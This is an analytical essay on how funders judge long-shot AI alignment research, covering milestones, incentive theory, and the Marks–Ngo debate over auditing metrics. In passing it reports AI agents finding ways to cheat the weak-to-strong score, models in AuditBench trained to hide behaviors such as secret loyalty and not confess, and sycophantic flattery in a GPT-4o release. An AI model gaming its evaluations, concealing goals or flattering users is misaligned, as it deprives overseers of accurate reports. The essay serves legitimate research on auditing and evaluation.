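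The HHMI result is harder to apply to alignment. Azoulay and colleagues could compare hundreds of scientists, but there are far fewer long-shot alignment programs. If patient funding doubled a program's chance of success from 5% to 10%, a funder would need about 430 programs under each kind of funding to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Alignment funders will probably never learn from their own results which approach works better, so they have to rely on evidence from fields with enough cases to compare.

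The HHMI study also relied on citations, which measure how much other scientists use a paper. Citations are a rough proxy for progress in medicine, but they can be badly misleading in alignment. The 2023 and 2024 papers on sparse autoencoders led to a lot of further work, so they would have counted as hits by citations before the method was tested against linear probes.

Time may be the most important difference between biomedical and alignment research. HHMI could wait ten years for a result because it would still be useful then. If people build very capable AI within a few years, an alignment result that arrives afterward may be of little use. In Manso's example, the new method needed five years to come out ahead. The conclusion is about the same when the deadline is unknown: trying the new method is barely worthwhile if there is a 20% chance each year that time runs out, and not worthwhile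 if the chance is 25%.

The example assumes that the conventional method works half the time, but many people who fund long-shot alignment research would dispute that. They think ordinary methods, such as training on human approval, have little chance of keeping a superhuman system safe. If that chance is below 30%, the new method is the better bet even with only one year left. How patient a funder should be with a program therefore depends on how well they think the conventional method will work.

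Each period in Manso's model is a round of trying something and learning from it, and a round needn't take a year. Where AI agents can make the attempts, a funder could tolerate several early failures and still have an answer within months, though a patient funder of agent foundations still has to wait years.

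## How visible milestones change what researchers work on

The eight cases relied on very different signals, and some of those signals matched later events much better than others.

| Case | Signal | Who judged it | What they took it to show | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's papers, 2016 | Expert reviews | Open Philanthropy's advisors and outside academics | Limited progress and little relevance to AI risk | Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant a year later, and companies built the most capable AI with deep learning, where the advisors expected MIRI's work to help least |
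| Logical induction | Theorems | Mathematicians, and one reviewer for Open Philanthropy | A better understanding of ideal reasoning | The theorems hold, but people still disagree about their relevance |
| MIRI's private research, 2017–2020 | MIRI's yearly reports | MIRI's leaders | Steady progress | The leaders gave up on it as their main effort |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Error compared with random sampling | Mostly a computer | That researchers can explain what a network does | ARC beat sampling on wide random networks but not on a trained network with 432 parameters |
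| Sparse autoencoders | Toy models, then scores for reconstruction, sparsity and readability | The researchers who built them | That the method finds the features a model uses | Simple baselines did at least as well in most practical tests |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Share of the performance gap recovered | An automatic score | That weak supervisors can train stronger models | AI agents raised the score to 0.97, but a trial on a production model showed no clear gain |
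| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Dated milestones | ARIA | Whether teams could build a gatekeeper for AI | ARIA changed the plan before the first date |
| Biomedical grants | Review scores and citations | Panels of scientists, and the scientists who cited the papers | Which research was promising | Scores separated strong applications from weak ones but were little help in choosing among the best |

Theorems and expert reviews were fairly reliable signals on narrow questions. A correct proof stays correct, and the 2016 advisors' doubts about relevance fit what has happened in AI since, though that doesn't prove the advisors were right.

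The scores for sparse autoencoders and MIRI's reports on its private research were poor guides to progress, and in both cases the researchers had chosen how to judge their own work. ARC also chose its own test, but that test uses random sampling as a baseline, and ARC can't change how well random sampling performs.

It is too early to judge ARC's target or the weak-to-strong score. ARIA's original milestones never got a fair test, because ARIA dropped the team that several of them depended on.

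Some alignment researchers think visible milestones do harm even when they measure something real. They argue that funders reward work they can check, which often isn't the hard part of the problem, and that researchers follow the rewards. If they are right, the hard part gets less attention than it would without milestones.

### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives an economic model of this problem. It begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Some teachers even cheated, including one in South Carolina who gave students answers to the state tests in 1989 to improve her own rating.

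In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides time among several tasks and has no preference among them. The worker is happy to work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed wage but needs extra pay to do more. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if one task is essential but impossible to measure, the employer should pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even if another task is useful and easy to measure. They think this is why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time. A homeowner can measure a delay, but not how careful the builder is or how helpful the builder's advice is. Commercial buyers, who can specify and check quality, often do offer such bonuses.

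Suppose a researcher will gladly work 40 hours a week for a salary and has no preference between working on the hard core of a problem, which nobody can measure, and producing results that a funder can count. Both are necessary, so let the value of a week be the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. On a plain salary, the researcher will split the time evenly if the funder asks, and the week is worth 20 × 20 = 400. If the funder adds a bonus for countable results, the researcher might work 45 hours but spend all of them on those results, so the week is worth 0 × 45 = 0. Because the researcher has no preference, even a tiny bonus is enough to shift all the hours to countable results.

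Most alignment researchers care which problems they work on. Someone who would give up $5 an hour to work on the hard part will ignore a bonus of $4 an hour for working on something else, but will switch completely for $6.

Measured work can also help with the hard part. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general model, if the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus is

value of an extra hour of measured work − (hours of unmeasured work it displaces × value of an hour of that work).

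Suppose an hour of measured work is worth 3 and an hour on the hard part is worth 10. If each measured hour takes half an hour away from the hard part, the best bonus per measured hour is 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −2, so the funder should discourage measured work. But if each measured hour leads the researcher to spend an extra 12 minutes on the hard part, the best bonus is 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.

A milestone is harmful when reaching it takes time away from the hard part. ARC's benchmark seems to have directed time toward the hard part, since it led the researchers to fix their algorithm. Scores for sparse autoencoders probably took time away from it, since researchers improving reconstruction could have been testing whether the method was useful.

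### Looking where the light is

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who has worked for years on the theory of agents and concepts, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most alignment researchers are like the drunk man in an old joke who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. The essay is about how this could have happened, and he doesn't try to prove that it has.

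He imagines two new researchers on short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of ARC's first report. After a few months she understands why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. This process can change what a field works on even if nobody is chasing money.

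Suppose 100 researchers are evenly split between a hard problem and an easy one. Each year, funders renew 90% of the grants for the easy problem and 50% of the grants for the hard one. Newcomers replace the researchers who lose their grants, and half of them choose each problem. After five years, 22 people are working on the hard problem, and the number eventually settles at about 17, even though no one has switched problems and half of the newcomers still choose the hard one.

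Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones. He also thinks many newcomers notice the hard problem, can't see where to start, give up, and then find a reason to justify it. One reader doubted this because people in the field gain respect for pointing out new difficulties, though that is much easier than spending three years working on one.

He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics PhD and letting them form a community mostly separate from the present field. In his experience, such people quickly see ways to start on the hard problems. That may be true, but seeing a way to start is a weak signal of progress, as MIRI's private research showed.

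### Which part is the hard part?

Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) examines whether each of several other researchers' plans addresses the difficulty that worries him most. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will rapidly extend to new areas, while the good behavior it learned in training will not. He compares this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants, but people invented birth control once they were capable enough.

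Soares thought most of the plans assumed this difficulty away. For example, a plan to train AI to be truthful doesn't explain how truthfulness would survive such a change. He strongly supported interpretability work but wrote that its progress was "consistent with never hitting the more ambitious targets". He made an exception for Wentworth's idea that all capable minds may share a format for concepts, because it would address the difficulty if it worked. But he doubted it would, and had the impression that Wentworth was by then mostly working on something else.

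A researcher at ARC replied that Soares's "hard part" was too vague to guide anyone. ARC's researchers write down specific ways an AI system might gain new abilities, then ask whether their method would keep up. They had found real problems this way, but none that looked like the one Soares described, and existing methods failed for more basic reasons. A critic of ARC objected that stating the problem precisely might itself be the hard part, in which case a group that worked only on precisely stated problems would never get to it.

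ARC's method can miss a danger that nobody knows how to describe. But a funder who acts on a danger that only a few people perceive has to rely completely on those people, as MIRI's donors did.

### How well the cases fit the argument

There is good evidence that funders reward what they can check. The size of Open Philanthropy's early grants to MIRI reflected its reviews of MIRI's papers, and smaller donors gave less after MIRI's research became private. But a funder that expects most of its grants to fail can support work it can't check, as Open Philanthropy did in 2020 when it gave MIRI a large grant while most of that research was still secret.

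The cases only partly support the claim that the parts of a problem that people can check are not the hard parts. The claim fits sparse autoencoders, where readable features were much easier to produce than a useful tool. It also fits the parts of ARC's plan that have no score, such as building a detector that a clever model can't fool. But ARC's test on trained networks is easy to check and extremely hard to pass, and the same is probably true of the weak-to-strong experiment in which the student can easily copy its teacher's answers.

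Wei Dai makes a broader version of the claim in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. He thinks problems that company leaders can't see are also likely to be hard for researchers and funders to see, so few people work on them. He therefore considers making such a problem visible almost as good as solving it. One reader replied that visible problems may be the more important ones, and asked for examples of obscure problems that had later become obviously important. Dai listed problems he had tried to explain over the years, some of which had become easier for others to see.

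Not all researchers follow the rewards. People in Ederer and Manso's lemonade-stand experiment did, as did the AI agents that found ways to cheat on the weak-to-strong score, but MIRI deliberately did not. In comments that Soares passed to Open Philanthropy before its 2016 review, Yudkowsky warned that people competing to look impressive gravitate to problems where they can produce difficult proofs. Soares wrote that MIRI looked for questions that fit badly into academic fields, expecting some of them to be deep without being especially hard.

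Improving scores seem to have been enough to keep the researchers who built sparse autoencoders working on them, even though no funder paid them per feature. So a visible signal can misdirect researchers even when they aren't trying to please anyone.

### Should alignment research have a score?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks having too few visible signals is a bigger problem. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), he compares alignment with the design of new network architectures, where researchers agree on what to improve and how to measure it. He thinks that without such agreement in alignment, newcomers don't know what to work on, the field can't tell which approaches are paying off, and a few prominent people end up deciding what matters. A project may get no clear feedback until its paper is out.

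His proposal is for alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for hidden goals or bad behavior. Researchers would plant a flaw in a model, then let an AI agent try to find it. Anyone who invents an auditing tool could give it to the agent and see whether the agent succeeds more often, so researchers could compare very different tools using the same measure.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed. He wrote that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they mislead people. He also thinks the bigger a scientific advance is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. If physicists had adopted a score after Galileo, they would have missed most of what came later, because they wouldn't have known which numbers mattered. Ngo thinks it is healthy for newcomers to a confusing field to be unsure what to do. Their job is to understand the subject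 and let observations of the world correct them, whatever their colleagues think.

Marks agreed that a bad metric is worse than none, but said he was proposing one particular metric after working on the problem for a long time. He also argued that the best way to show an insight is real is to solve a problem nobody else can, as physicists did in 1945 with the atomic bomb. This leaves the narrower question of whether finding planted flaws is good practice for finding real ones.

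Others in the discussion had doubts about that. Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, worried that the test models would differ too much from the dangerous ones. Today's models are bad at keeping secrets, so an auditor can often expose them just by asking varied questions, and he doesn't expect that to work on the dangerous ones. Fabien Roger thought most of the value lay in building good test models. He expected a given tool to nearly always find a particular flaw or nearly always miss it, so he cared little whether an agent's success rate rose from 50% to 60%. Good test models take a lot of work to build, though. Marks estimated that the first had taken one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and that he could now build another in 1.5 to 3 months.

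*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* acknowledges in an appendix that there was only one good test model for open-ended audits, and that researchers who practiced only on planted flaws might develop tools that work on nothing else. Marks suggested also testing agents on flaws that arose by accident in commercial models, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

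About six months later, Sheshadri, Ewart, Marks and colleagues (2026) released a larger test, Anthropic's *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. They then gave an auditing agent 13 sets of tools. They found that the most effective tools overall used another model to write many varied questions for the model being audited. Tools for inspecting a model's internals helped mainly with the models that were easier to audit. Some tools that produced accurate evidence on their own did not help the agent, because it rarely used them, couldn't pick out the useful evidence or drew the wrong conclusion from it.

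That last finding supports Marks. A researcher who tested such a tool on its own would have counted it as a success, much as interpretability researchers did with readable features.

But a later result could support Ngo. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that comparing a model's weights with those of a reference model gave large gains on some of the 56 models. The planted behavior was concentrated in one main direction of the difference. This may be generally true of how models acquire flaws, or it may result from how the researchers planted them. The method scores well either way, so researchers still need to test it on flaws that nobody planted.

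### Programs that judge themselves

Ngo thinks great researchers can judge the quality of their own work. MIRI's private research is a reason not to rely on this, because its able and honest researchers still expected exciting results a year before their leaders gave up on the research.

Ngo could reply that he wants researchers to be corrected by feedback from the world, and that MIRI's project offered few chances for this. That is fair, but it limits his argument to research that experiments can show to be wrong. One reader of his exchange with Marks pointed out that if good alignment research is hard to recognize, feedback from the world helps mainly people who already understand the subject well. Everyone else has to rely on the opinions of others, and most people who fund long-shot programs seem to be in that position.

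Researchers can also fool themselves even when they have experiments. One group that tested probes built from sparse autoencoders did so until it found stronger baselines.

A failed program may still have been worth trying. In a discussion of *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee gave the personal opinion that an ambitious research push, dated there to 2020 and 2021, had been "absolutely the right bet" even though it had produced essentially nothing. That may well be true, but outsiders can't tell a good bet that failed from a bad one unless someone wrote down its odds of success at the start.

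### Remedies

Writing forecasts before a review takes little effort, and it helped in 2016, when Soares's forecasts showed that MIRI had expected the doubts about relevance but not the gap in a proof. Open Philanthropy also invited him to suggest a better test, and other funders could do the same.

Soares's forecasts would have been much more useful alongside a skeptic's. If a supporter gives a program a 60% chance of reaching some result within a year and a skeptic gives it 10%, at least one of them should learn a lot from what happens. If both say 60%, the outcome won't help resolve their disagreement, and the funder should look for a different milestone.

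Reviewers should also judge progress and relevance separately, as Open Philanthropy's advisors did. For sparse autoencoders in 2024, the two judgments would have differed sharply. The funder also has to keep the two judgments separate when it makes its decision, which Open Philanthropy did better in 2016 than in 2017.

Setting milestones on the hardest part of a problem is good advice, but people disagree about which part that is. Soares would be impressed by a method for building a highly capable AI that reliably pursues a very simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, but that is far too distant to serve as a milestone. A funder could instead ask a well-informed critic to choose something researchers can attempt now, as Daniel Dewey did for MIRI's theories. ARC's researchers have already named following a network's structure through training as their weak point.

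Hard milestones will leave many people with nothing to show, so funders should also give credit for a clear explanation of why an approach fails. Alice had such an explanation after a few months. Later researchers learned more from the failure of utility indifference as an off switch than they do from most successful papers. In the example of 100 researchers, raising the renewal rate for the hard problem from 50% to 80% would increase the number who end up working on it from about 17 to 33.

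The best evidence for using several signals at once comes from Anthropic's AI agents. Their gains carried over to a secret benchmark when they had worked on several other benchmarks, but not when they had worked on only one. The signals also have to be able to disagree. Sparse autoencoders had three scores, but a deliberately bad autoencoder could still do well on them. The weak-to-strong tests on chat, coding and a production model did disagree, which was much more informative than three high scores would have been.

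Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. They show that an employer should do this even when the workers are equally able, and should give stronger incentives to the one whose work is easy to measure. An alignment funder could pay some groups to improve a score on auditing and give others a steady salary to work on agent foundations. Marks could then have his metric without imposing it on the kind of research Ngo wants to protect. The groups on salary would still occasionally need an outside reader, as MIRI did between 2017 and 2020.
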